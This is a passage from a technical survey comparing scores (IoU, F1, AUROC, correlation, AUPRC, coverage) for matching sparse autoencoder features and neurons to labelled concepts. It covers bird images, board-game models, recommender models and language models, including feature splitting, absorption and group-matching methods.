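Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that the evidence for concepts in single units is very weak. Even the best examples that Bau's team show have an IoU of at most 0.3, and the team never explain why a cut-off of 0.04 should be enough. In ResNet, the most interpretable network by their measure, only a small fraction of the units pass even that cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

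Part of this criticism is too harsh, because IoU is a strict measure. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.3 share 46% of their area. The fixed 0.5% rule also limits a unit's IoU. IoU can't exceed the size of the smaller region divided by the size of the larger, so a unit that is on at 0.5% of positions can reach at most about 0.25 for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels. For a concept that covers more than 12.5%, it can't reach 0.04. (These limits are approximate for concepts that the method scores on only some of the images.) A perfect detector of a common concept would therefore fail the test, because the method counts it as off in most of the places where it responds.

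Neither point justifies the 0.04 cut-off, though. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share less than 8% of their area, and few people would call a unit with so little overlap a detector.

One way to interpret a low overlap is to compare it with what is achievable. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) find the SAE feature with the best F1 for each class of object or region in a set of pixel-labelled scenes, then divide that F1 by the F1 of a linear probe for the same class. On DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, an ordinary TopK SAE reached 57.5% of the probe's F1.

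They blame part of the gap on holes in the features' activation maps. A standard SAE processes each patch of an image separately, so its training doesn't discourage it from using different features for neighbouring patches of the same lawn. They added a penalty that encourages some features to agree across neighbouring patches, and the score rose to 65.4%. It also improved for the three other kinds of SAE they tried, though reconstruction got worse. A ranking score on whole images would probably miss much of this difference, since a feature with holes can still have high values on the right images.

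### Where to put the cut-off

Unlike AUROC, IoU and F1 depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as on. Network Dissection sets this threshold at a fixed quantile of each unit's activations, which works for any unit, including neurons that are almost never exactly zero. But this makes every unit fire equally often, which is wrong if attributes differ in prevalence.

For SAE features, the above-zero rule that Klotz's group use requires no tuning, but it counts the weakest firings the same as the strongest. For example, the Arabic-script feature was unreliable when barely active, so a higher cut-off would improve its precision but lose some recall.

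Karvonen and colleagues therefore set the cut-off at a fraction $t$ of each feature's maximum value and search for the best $t$. The best fraction was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2, which suggests that the above-zero rule is often close to optimal for SAEs. A weakness of this approach is that the cut-off depends on one extreme value. In the small example, the largest value is 2.1, so every firing still counts with a fraction of 0.1. If the false alarm had the value 10, the same fraction would put the cut-off at 1.0, and the feature would no longer count as on for the wing at 0.8.

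There is also a choice between one cut-off for all attributes and a separate one for each. The definition of coverage that Karvonen's team print is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of attributes and $\phi_{i,t}$ is feature $i$ turned into ones and zeros at fraction $t$. This formula lets each attribute have its own $t$, although their description of the search suggests a single $t$ for all of them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, move the maximum over $t$ outside the sum, so that all attributes share one cut-off. That version can never give a higher score than the printed one, so coverage figures are only comparable if the studies used the same rule.

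### The board-game study

Karvonen and colleagues applied coverage to the chess and Othello models described earlier. Each model has eight layers and represents a game position with 512 numbers per layer. They trained SAEs on the output of the sixth layer, with dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features. Because the features tend to track "my king" and "your king" instead of white and black, they used only the activations just before White's move.

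Interpreting the results required two baselines: an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights, which has learned nothing about the game, and a set of linear probes. The table gives the best coverage for which piece stands on which square.

| | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |

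The SAEs clearly found something the models learned in training, but the Othello baseline is high, so the coverage of 0.52 there is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The probes show that nearly all the information about the board is available in the layer, so a coverage of about 0.5 reflects how the SAEs divide that information among features. There usually isn't a separate feature for each square and piece. Karvonen's team also measured board reconstruction and found that combinations of features recovered much more of the board.

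Coverage also distinguished between SAEs that scored the same on older measures. For a given number of active features, dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features preserved the model's predictions equally well, but the larger ones had better coverage. The team had expected the larger dictionaries to be better and took the result as support for the measure. The support is weak, because coverage uses the best feature for each attribute, and a larger dictionary has more features to choose from.

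A comparison at equal dictionary size gives better evidence. The team introduced a training method called p-annealing, which starts with the L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a count of active features. This improved coverage over the standard method and matched Gated SAEs, which require more compute but avoid the downward bias of the L1 penalty.

### Later uses of coverage

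Other researchers soon used the board games as a benchmark. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests SAEs whose dictionaries consist of nested parts, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. On the board-game measures, these SAEs did about as well as four other kinds when at most 150 features were active, and somewhat worse above that, so the benchmark showed little difference between designs. One explanation in the paper is that 150 active features is already a lot for a model with only 512 numbers per layer.

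*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) used coverage to score a chess model's own neurons, without an SAE. The model, MoE-X, divides a layer into eight small networks called experts and uses two of them for each token. Its coverage was 0.428, compared with 0.356 for an ordinary model and 0.424 for Switch, an existing design with experts. Several architectures previously proposed as more interpretable scored below the ordinary model.

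The comparison with the ordinary model favors MoE-X, because Yang's team matched the number of parameters in use for each token, but coverage is computed by searching all the neurons. MoE-X has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, which gives 16,384 candidates, while the ordinary model has only 4,096. The same problem affects their finding that the neurons of a very wide ordinary model beat an SAE, 0.53 to 0.45, since the wide layer had 8,192 neurons and the SAE had 4,096 features. The comparison between MoE-X and Switch doesn't have this problem, but the difference is only 0.004.

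By late 2026, researchers were also using coverage to choose SAEs. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs to test whether SAEs help detect illegal moves in Othello. They first picked the best SAE of each design by averaging coverage with three other measures. These eight SAEs had about 219 active features on average, so for the final comparison they used the SAE of each design that came closest to that number. A Gated SAE detected illegal moves best, with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the raw activations.

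### Correlation in recommender models

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) state most directly that correlation is better than AUROC, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*. They trained SAEs with 2,048 features on two small models, GPTRec and BERT4Rec, that predict which film a person will watch next. The models had seen only viewing histories, so the films' genres could serve as attributes. A second dataset covered music. For each feature-genre pair, they computed correlation, AUROC and recall, which they call sensitivity.

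They write that, "according to our observations", correlation agrees better with the quality of the match, and that AUROC may favour features with low precision. They report no experiment that tests this, such as asking people to judge the features that rank highest on each score. Their tables list only the feature with the highest correlation for each genre, so readers can't see which features had the highest AUROC.

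The tables do contain some indirect evidence, however. Take the features for film noir and science fiction in BERT4Rec:

| | Share of data | Correlation | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film noir | 1.1% | 0.247 | 0.775 | 0.747 |
| Science fiction | 18.2% | 0.380 | 0.687 | 0.577 |

The film-noir feature ranks first by AUROC, and the science-fiction feature ranks first by correlation. The table doesn't give their precision, but the other figures limit its range. The ranges here assume that when a feature fires on both a film in the genre and a film outside it, the film in the genre gets the higher value at least half the time. The film-noir feature must then fire on at least 20% of films outside the genre, so its precision is between 1% and 4%. The precision of the science-fiction feature is between 21% and 39%. AUROC does rank the less precise feature higher here, as Klenitskiy's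 team say, although a precision of 4% would still be several times the share of film noir in the data.

They also raised the values of five BERT4Rec features to see whether the model would recommend more films of the matching genre. This worked for action, science fiction, fantasy and children's films. Raising the "Western" feature mostly produced war films, and the team concluded that the SAE had learned no real feature for Westerns. This feature had the lowest correlation of all 19 genres, 0.158, but its AUROC of 0.642 was higher than those of the action, fantasy and children's features, which did work. Correlation was therefore the better indicator of the bad match here. However, this is a single case, and Westerns make up only 1.5% of the data, which tends to lower the correlation of any imperfect feature.

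Klenitskiy's team also used correlation to compare SAE features with neurons and linear probes. For GPTRec on films, the best SAE feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best neuron and about 0.7 for linear probes. Pop music, which makes up 45% of the music data, was an exception, because a single neuron tracked it much better than any SAE feature did. The team thinks pop is too broad for a sparse feature, so each feature captures only part of it.

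## The view that an attribute may be spread over several features

Klenitskiy's team suspects that several features each capture part of pop music. If so, the score of the best single feature understates what the SAE has learned about the genre. The large gap between coverage and the linear probes' scores on the board games suggests the same thing. Some researchers therefore score a group of features against each attribute, whereas INVERT combined several labels to describe one feature.

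### Splitting, absorption and composition

In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary has several specific features where a smaller one had a single general feature. For example, an SAE might have one feature for the striped wings of sparrows and another for those of wrens, instead of one for all striped wings. If each fires on half of the striped wings and on nothing else, each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, while the two together have an F1 of 1.

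*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, in which one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this split much of a problem, since both features are easy to find.

They are more worried about *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature already carries its information. Suppose every cardinal in the data has a red belly. An SAE could represent a cardinal with both a red-belly feature and a cardinal feature. It could also include "red belly" in the direction of the cardinal feature and leave the red-belly feature at zero. If the two original directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty applies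 to a total of 2 in the first case. In the second, a single feature with value √2, about 1.41, gives the same reconstruction. Training therefore favours a red-belly feature that fires on every red belly except those of cardinals.

Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with artificial activations made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. In Gemma, a feature for tokens starting with "S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", while a feature for that word did. Deleting the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter, but deleting it had little effect once the team had removed the part of it that pointed in the linear probe's direction for "starts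 with S".

Absorption is hard to spot by inspection because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the examples that activate the general feature most strongly can all still be correct. Chanin's team found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. The size of this increase is uncertain because the rates depend on three thresholds that the team set by hand and, according to the 2026 survey, nobody has estimated the false positives. The team expects that they undercounted, since their measure misses cases where several features absorb an attribute together.

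In *composition*, by contrast, the features that make up an attribute also serve other attributes. Klotz and colleagues suggest that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for "yellow". Suppose this feature fires on 200 photographs of birds with some yellow on them, including all 50 with a yellow throat. Its recall for "yellow throat" is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. The score can rise only if another feature narrows "yellow" down to the throat, so adding more features for "yellow" won't help.

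So splitting and absorption call for joining features with OR, and composition calls for something closer to AND.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

Klotz's group build their groups with OR. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), adapts an older technique from signal processing that explains a signal one component at a time. For one attribute, it works as follows:

1. Turn every feature into ones and zeros, with any value above zero counting as on.
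2. Put all inputs that have the attribute on a list of unexplained inputs.
3. Pick the feature with the highest $F_\beta$ score against that list.
4. Join it to the group by OR, so that the group fires wherever any member fires.
5. Take every input on which the new feature fires off the list.
6. Compare the group with the full attribute. If its F1 has not risen, drop the new feature and stop. Otherwise return to step 3, unless the group has reached its maximum size $k$.

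The score in step 3 is a generalisation of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is F1, which weights misses and false alarms equally. With $\beta = 0.5$, a false alarm adds 1 to the denominator and a miss adds 0.25, so the score favours precision.

Take ten photographs, of which numbers 1 to 5 show a striped wing, and an SAE with three features:

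| Feature | Fires on photographs | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| C | 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, FBMP picks B, which leaves photographs 4 and 5 unexplained. C now scores 1, while A scores only 0.23 because its firings on photographs 1, 2 and 3 count as false alarms once B has explained them. FBMP therefore adds C. B and C together fire on exactly the five striped wings, which raises the group's F1 from 0.75 to 1. The search stops because F1 can't go any higher.

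With $\beta = 1$, FBMP starts with A and then adds C. The group covers all five striped wings but also fires on photograph 6, so its final F1 is 0.91. Because features are joined by OR, adding one can fix misses but can't remove false alarms, which is why Klotz and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of at most 1. On CUB they found that $\beta = 1$ gave a high score after the first pick, but the score soon stopped improving. Lower values needed larger groups but reached higher final scores. They chose 0.5 as a compromise.

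The example also shows why one can't just pick the features with the highest individual F1 scores. Those are A and B, but B adds nothing to A, so the pair scores 0.80.

(The formula that Klotz's group print for the overall score joins the features with AND. This looks like a misprint, since their algorithm and text use OR. Under AND, the group of B and C would never fire.)

FBMP does not solve composition, though, even for the "striped belly" that the team uses to motivate it. If OR joins the features for stripes and for bellies, the combination fires on every visible belly, striped or not. AND would also be wrong for a bird with striped wings and a plain belly, because neither feature depends on where the stripes are. The same problem appears in the team's "orange upperparts" example, where three of the four photographs with the highest values in the matched group showed birds that were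 orange underneath.

### What groups add on birds and everyday scenes

With $\beta = 1$, FBMP starts from the single feature with the best F1 and adds another only if F1 rises, so a group's F1 on the images used for the search is never lower than that feature's. A higher raw score is therefore not evidence that attributes are spread over several features. Klotz and colleagues instead report the score after subtracting that of an untrained SAE under the same procedure, and this difference does not necessarily increase when features are grouped.

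Groups of up to three features beat single features for all four kinds of SAE tested (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU), on both CUB and COCO, and for features from both CLIP and DINOv2. On CUB, the advantage was larger for DINOv2 than for CLIP. On COCO with CLIP, it was smaller for JumpReLU than for the other kinds. Most of the best scores came from $\beta = 0.5$. On CUB, every SAE for CLIP still scored well below a linear probe.

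Removing explained inputs at each step greatly improved the scores. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on COCO, FBMP limited to ten features had an adjusted score of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the ten features with the best individual F1. With 256 features, the scores were 0.34 and 0.08.

To see how large the groups become, the team allowed up to 20 features for each of the 312 CUB attributes, using a TopK SAE on CLIP. Half of the attributes needed at most five features, and very few needed more than ten. The team suggests that the SAE hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten. Scores levelled off after three features, so they made three the default limit.

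Klotz's group designed FBMP to ignore how strongly a feature fires, because they think a feature whose strength distinguishes several concepts should count as badly separated. They compared FBMP with a similar method that uses the raw values. On COCO the other method did about as well at small and moderate dictionary sizes, but on CUB it scored barely better than an untrained SAE. The comparison somewhat favours FBMP, because the final score is an F1 computed from on/off values, which FBMP also uses to choose its features. FBMP also did better when they tested the matches on edited images, which is a fairer comparison.

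### Probes restricted to k features

Language-model researchers usually measure the same thing with a *k-sparse probe*. They select $k$ features, often those whose average values differ most between inputs with and without the attribute, and train a linear classifier on only those features. With $k = 1$, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) mostly uses, this is another search for the best single feature. With a larger $k$, each feature can have its own weight, including a negative one. If the classifier's cut-off is above what "yellow" or "throat" contributes alone, both must be on to reach it, so the classifier can express an AND that FBMP can't.

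Chanin and colleagues use these probes to detect splitting, and count a split whenever an added feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. For tokens starting with "L", adding a second feature raised F1 noticeably because that feature covered the other case of the letter. For "N", a second feature made almost no difference.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports current results for SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. It has two versions of k-sparse probing. These are the accuracies for an SAE with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B:

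| | One feature | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.852 |
| Newer version, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.800 |

Five features add 13 percentage points in one version and less than 4 in the other. The standard deviation between runs is below one point, far too small to explain this gap. The versions also train their classifiers differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attributes. If so, it makes little sense to ask how spread out attributes are in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the dataset when it varies the dictionary size, both with one feature and with 50.

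The right $k$ also depends on the attribute. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to calculate how closely each SAE recovered the true directions. When an attribute was a single known feature, the ranking of SAEs by probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the true ranking at $k = 4$, but only 0.49 at $k = 16$. When an attribute combined two or three known features with AND or OR, the correlation rose from 0.48 at $k = 1$ to 0.87 at $k = 16$.

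The drop for single features occurs because even a mediocre SAE can reach high accuracy when 16 features are used. At $k = 16$, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although the true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used up to 128 features per attribute because more features predicted better. They were testing whether SAEs make better classifiers than the usual methods, and found that logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average across 113 datasets.

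One of their tests also shows that a group can include features that have little to do with the attribute. To detect the phrase "living room", they selected the eight features that differed most between sentences with and without it. One responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to objects and materials for scientific experiments. When they changed the language of the sentences, the living-room feature alone had an AUROC 0.024 higher than all eight together.

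### Reconstructing a board from precise features

Karvonen and colleagues require every feature in a group to be precise but do not limit the group's size. For each property of the board, they collect all features with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games. They then predict that the property holds whenever any of these features fires, and calculate the F1 of the predicted boards on 1,000 other games.

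This suits features that detect common arrangements of pieces. A feature that fires only after White has castled on the king's side would be precise for both "king on G1" and "rook on F1", but it would miss many positions where just one of these is true. It would therefore add little to the best single-feature score for either attribute. The table shows this *board reconstruction* score beside the coverage figures reported earlier.

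| | Chess, best single features | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, best single features | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores confirm that the SAEs on the trained models had low coverage mostly because they divide the board among many features. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since coverage weights every property equally, while reconstruction averages over boards, which gives common properties more weight. But that can't explain why the random models score lower on reconstruction than on coverage while the trained models score higher. A random feature that is somewhat correlated with a property can get a modest F1, but it will rarely be right 95% of the time.

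### Concept cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare directions instead of firings. They start from a concept bottleneck model, the kind that Koh's team introduced, which predicts labelled attributes first and uses them to predict the class. Training it gives a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in activation space for each attribute. They then try to rebuild $\mathbf{v}$ from the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ of the SAE's features, using as few as possible:

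$$\min_{\alpha_j \ge 0}\ \Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_j \alpha_j \mathbf{d}_j \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j .$$

The weights can't be negative because an SAE only adds its features. The directions that such sums can reach form a cone, which gives the method its name. The second term is an L1 penalty, as in SAE training. The score is the total squared length of the rebuilt directions divided by that of the originals. Rocchi and colleagues call it coverage, but "cone coverage" is clearer because an unrelated F1 score has the same name.

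On CUB with ResNet-50, standard and JumpReLU SAEs had a cone coverage of 0.73, BatchTopK 0.64 and TopK 0.25. However, an untrained TopK SAE scored 0.65. On ImageNet with DINOv2, an untrained TopK SAE scored 0.87 and a trained one 0.01.

Random directions score well because they are spread across the whole space. By Wendel's theorem, if there are twice as many random directions as dimensions, there is an even chance that nonnegative sums of them can reach every point in the space. In a large layer, having three times as many directions as dimensions makes this almost certain. Rocchi's team mostly use dictionaries of twice the layer's dimension. At that size, cone coverage reflects how widely the features point more than what they mean. The team recognises this and reports three other measures, and the trained SAE ranked higher on all three.

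### Can a large dictionary match anything?

The result for random cones illustrates the main objection to scoring groups of features, that with enough features one can assemble almost any attribute. In the extreme case where each feature of an SAE fires on exactly one photograph, joining 100 features by OR could reproduce any attribute with 100 positive examples, even one assigned by coin toss.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that having many features can inflate even single-feature scores. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features while holding part of the weights at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.69 on probing with one feature, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The 0.69 overstates the role of chance, because some of these SAEs still learned when each feature should fire, which is all a probe uses.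 When the team fixed the encoder at random values, so that training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder, accuracy in one comparison was 0.65, against 0.70 for full training and 0.50 for guessing. That is still high for features with random directions, and searching over groups of features makes a high score by chance more likely.

The usual reply is to limit the number of features in a group. With at most three, the SAE that memorises single photographs could cover only 3 of the 100 positives, for an F1 of 0.06. A limit is less effective against features that fire on whole species. Suppose 12 equally common species have red bellies and the SAE has a perfect detector for each. All 12 detectors joined by OR would match "red belly" perfectly, and three would still reach an F1 of 0.40, although no feature responds to red bellies as such. Requiring a minimum precision wouldn't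 help, because every detector has perfect precision.

Another reply is to penalize each added feature. FBMP doesn't do this, and accepts any rise in F1 until it reaches the limit. Requiring a rise of at least 0.03, as Chanin's team do when they count splits, would remove members that contribute almost nothing. The cone method has an L1 penalty of this kind, but random directions still beat trained ones. A penalty makes groups smaller without making them meaningful, so it is still necessary to run the same search on an untrained SAE for comparison.

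## Which score to trust when an attribute is rare

Take 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a striped wing, and two SAE features that could be the best match. Feature A fires on 30 of the 50 striped wings and on 19 other photographs. Feature B fires on 45 of the 50 and on 190 others. If we treat both features as simply on or off, they score as follows:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
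| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Correlation | 0.59 | 0.36 |

A search by AUROC returns B, while a search by F1 or correlation returns A.

For an on/off feature, AUROC depends only on recall minus the false positive rate. Here, one percentage point of recall is half a photograph and one point of the false positive rate is 9.5 photographs, so 19 false alarms lower AUROC as much as one missed wing. B finds 15 more wings than A but raises 171 more false alarms, which offset only 9 of those wings, so B has the higher AUROC. This ratio of false alarms to missed wings is the number of inputs without the attribute divided by the number with it, so it would be 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at 1%.

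### Damaging the labels on purpose

To choose between scores without relying on taste, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them in a framework called NeuronEval. They reasoned that if a concept describes a neuron well, corrupting the concept's labels should lower the score.

The Missing Labels Test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too specific, like "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The Extra Labels Test labels random inputs as positive until there are about twice as many positive labels, which makes the concept too general, like "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. A score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, passes if it falls by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in each test, on both real and idealised neurons. The real neurons came from eight sets, including image classifiers, models of bird attributes and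 the language model GPT-2. The idealised neurons match a concept perfectly, at five prevalences from 49.9% down to 0.01%.

This paper swaps the names of precision and recall, and the swap also affects AUROC and AUPRC. In the paper, "Inverse AUC" means AUROC with the annotations as the truth, which is the usual direction for alignment scores. The table gives the usual names first. Its last column comes from a separate test, described below.

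| Usual name | Name in the paper | Missing labels, real neurons | Extra labels, real neurons | Neurons of known function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| AUROC, roles exchanged | AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| AUPRC, roles exchanged | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
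| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |

Five scores passed every test: correlation, F1, IoU, AUPRC with the roles exchanged, and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity has a separate flaw, however. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird model lowered the cosine score on neurons of known function from 0.90 to 0.04. AUPRC in the usual direction is a borderline case. It failed only for idealised neurons at a prevalence of almost 50%, so the failure hardly matters for rare attributes.

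AUROC failed the Missing Labels Test, and a short calculation shows why. Take a feature that matches an attribute perfectly, and let $\pi$ be the prevalence. Once half of the labels are gone, half of the firings count as false alarms, so precision is 0.5 and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 at any prevalence. But AUROC spreads these false alarms over all the inputs without the attribute, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\pi}{2(2-\pi)}.$$

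Suppose a feature matches an attribute exactly. Removing half of the labels makes half of the feature's firings wrong, but AUROC falls only to 0.987 if the original prevalence is 5%, and to 0.9997 if it is 0.1%. Doubling the labels instead makes the feature miss half of the attribute, which lowers AUROC to 0.75 at any prevalence. AUROC's low sensitivity to wrong firings also explains why INVERT, the method of Bykov and colleagues, favours very narrow concepts.

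### How much the failure means

A fall of 0.013 at a prevalence of 5% is well above the 0.001 needed to pass the test. For idealised neurons, AUROC failed only at prevalences of 0.1% and below. On CUB, restricted to the 112 attributes that occur in at least 5% of images, AUROC passed both tests for every neuron. Its low average comes from the other datasets, such as ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images.

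Even on ImageNet, AUROC usually fell, as it should. For the output neurons of one classifier, it fell by more than 0.001 in only 21% of cases, but by more than 0.0001 in 78%. Oikarinen's team reply that the exact threshold is unimportant. As an attribute gets rarer, the fall in AUROC shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any threshold, whereas the fall in F1 stays at one third.

This reply is convincing for real features, which are never perfect. If "dog" scores only 0.0003 higher than "poodle" for a dog feature, a slightly stronger response to poodles is enough to reverse the order. The team also repeated the test using the largest subclass of each of 400 broad categories instead of random deletions. AUROC fell by enough in 54% of cases, compared with 52% for random deletions, while correlation fell by enough in every case in both versions.

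On the output neurons of a scene classifier, F1 passed the Missing Labels Test only 57% of the time, below its average. In addition, two of the eight sets consisted of hidden neurons with no known concept, and the team assigned each of these neurons the concept with the highest IoU, which favors IoU and therefore F1.

When an attribute is rare, most of a random sample will lack it, so labelling the sample seems wasteful. Some researchers instead take half of the sample from the inputs where the feature is most active. Correlation computed on such a sample passed the Extra Labels Test only 60% of the time, because oversampling these inputs makes correlation behave like precision. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers can still oversample them if they correct for it when computing the score.

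### Neurons whose function is known

The damaged labels show whether a score changes when there is an error, but not whether it can be used to identify the right answer among many candidates. To test this, the team used neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every neuron-concept pair and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, and guessing gives about 0. The last column of the table shows the average over ten such experiments. Correlation did best, with an average rank of 1.6 among the scores.

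The 0.69 for AUPRC covers widely varying results. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are all equally common, AUPRC had the best result of any score, 0.9999. Adding 400 broader categories lowered it to 0.11, while correlation fell only from 0.9998 to 0.94 and AUROC from 0.94 to 0.81. The experiment pools pairs from all concepts, and AUPRC is higher for common concepts even when a feature is useless, so wrong pairs with broad categories can score higher than correct pairs with narrow ones. A neuron for one breed of dog will also have high precision for "dog" and "animal". Neither problem arises when comparing features for a single attribute, so the 0.69 is not a reason to avoid AUPRC in that case.

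CUB is again an exception. For the neurons of a concept bottleneck model, AUROC was 0.90, correlation was 0.89 and F1 was only 0.64. For linear probes on CLIP, AUROC was 0.37, correlation was 0.47 and F1 was 0.28. One likely reason is that the team computed F1 using the same firing rate for every neuron, regardless of how common the attribute was, similar to Network Dissection. SAE features would not have this disadvantage because they have a natural cut-off at zero.

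None of the ten experiments used SAE features, and people had chosen in advance what almost all the neurons should detect. Oikarinen's team warns that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. The results are good evidence that correlation handles rare concepts well, but weaker evidence about how the scores would rank SAE features.

### Scores that move with prevalence

Those who defend AUROC point out that the alternatives mix the quality of a feature with the prevalence of the attribute. To see this, keep the recall and false positive rates of A and B fixed and change only the prevalence:

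| Prevalence | AUROC, A and B | F1, A and B | Correlation, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 and 0.85 | 0.34 and 0.08 | 0.36 and 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.79 and 0.85 | 0.61 and 0.32 | 0.59 and 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.79 and 0.85 | 0.74 and 0.86 | 0.63 and 0.70 |

Feature A detects the attribute equally well in every row, yet its F1 more than doubles as prevalence rises. The ranking of the two features also changes, with B scoring higher on F1 above about 25% prevalence and on correlation above about a third. A researcher who finds an F1 of 0.34 for "striped wing" and 0.74 for "black eye" therefore can't conclude that the model represents eyes better.

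Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, demonstrated this with simulations. They drew scores for three classifiers of different quality and varied the share of positives from 1% to 50%, with 1,000 repetitions for each combination. AUROC stayed constant and AUPRC changed drastically. The cause is precision, which depends on recall $t$, the false positive rate $f$ and the prevalence:

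$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Subtracting the score of a useless feature does not correct for prevalence. Richardson's team tried subtracting the chance level from AUPRC, dividing by it and rescaling the range, but none of these removed the dependence on prevalence, because the size of this dependence differs between classifiers. With F1, a feature that always fires scores 0.02, 0.10 and 0.67 at the three prevalences in the table. Subtracting these from feature A's scores leaves 0.32, 0.51 and 0.07, which vary more in relative terms than the raw scores. A better correction for on/off features is to choose one reference prevalence and use the formula to recompute each feature's F1 from its $t$ and $f$ at that prevalence.

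AUROC is independent of prevalence only if the added inputs resemble the existing ones. Suppose someone adds 9,000 photographs of cars and furniture to the 1,000 birds, and neither feature fires on any of them. B's false positive rate falls from 20% to 1.9%, and its AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.94, while its F1 stays at 0.32. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern in real antibody data, where adding easy negatives raised AUROC and left AUPRC unchanged. They argue, fairly, that the higher AUROC correctly reflects an easier task. But annotated attributes are often rare because the collection contains many unrelated images, so a high AUROC for "striped wing" on ImageNet may mostly show that the feature doesn't fire on unrelated images such as furniture.

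### The dispute over AUPRC

Machine-learning textbooks often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still does, arguing that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that when there are many negatives, even many false positives barely raise the false positive rate.

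In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this recommendation is wrong as a general rule. They found 424 papers that make the recommendation. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't contain it.

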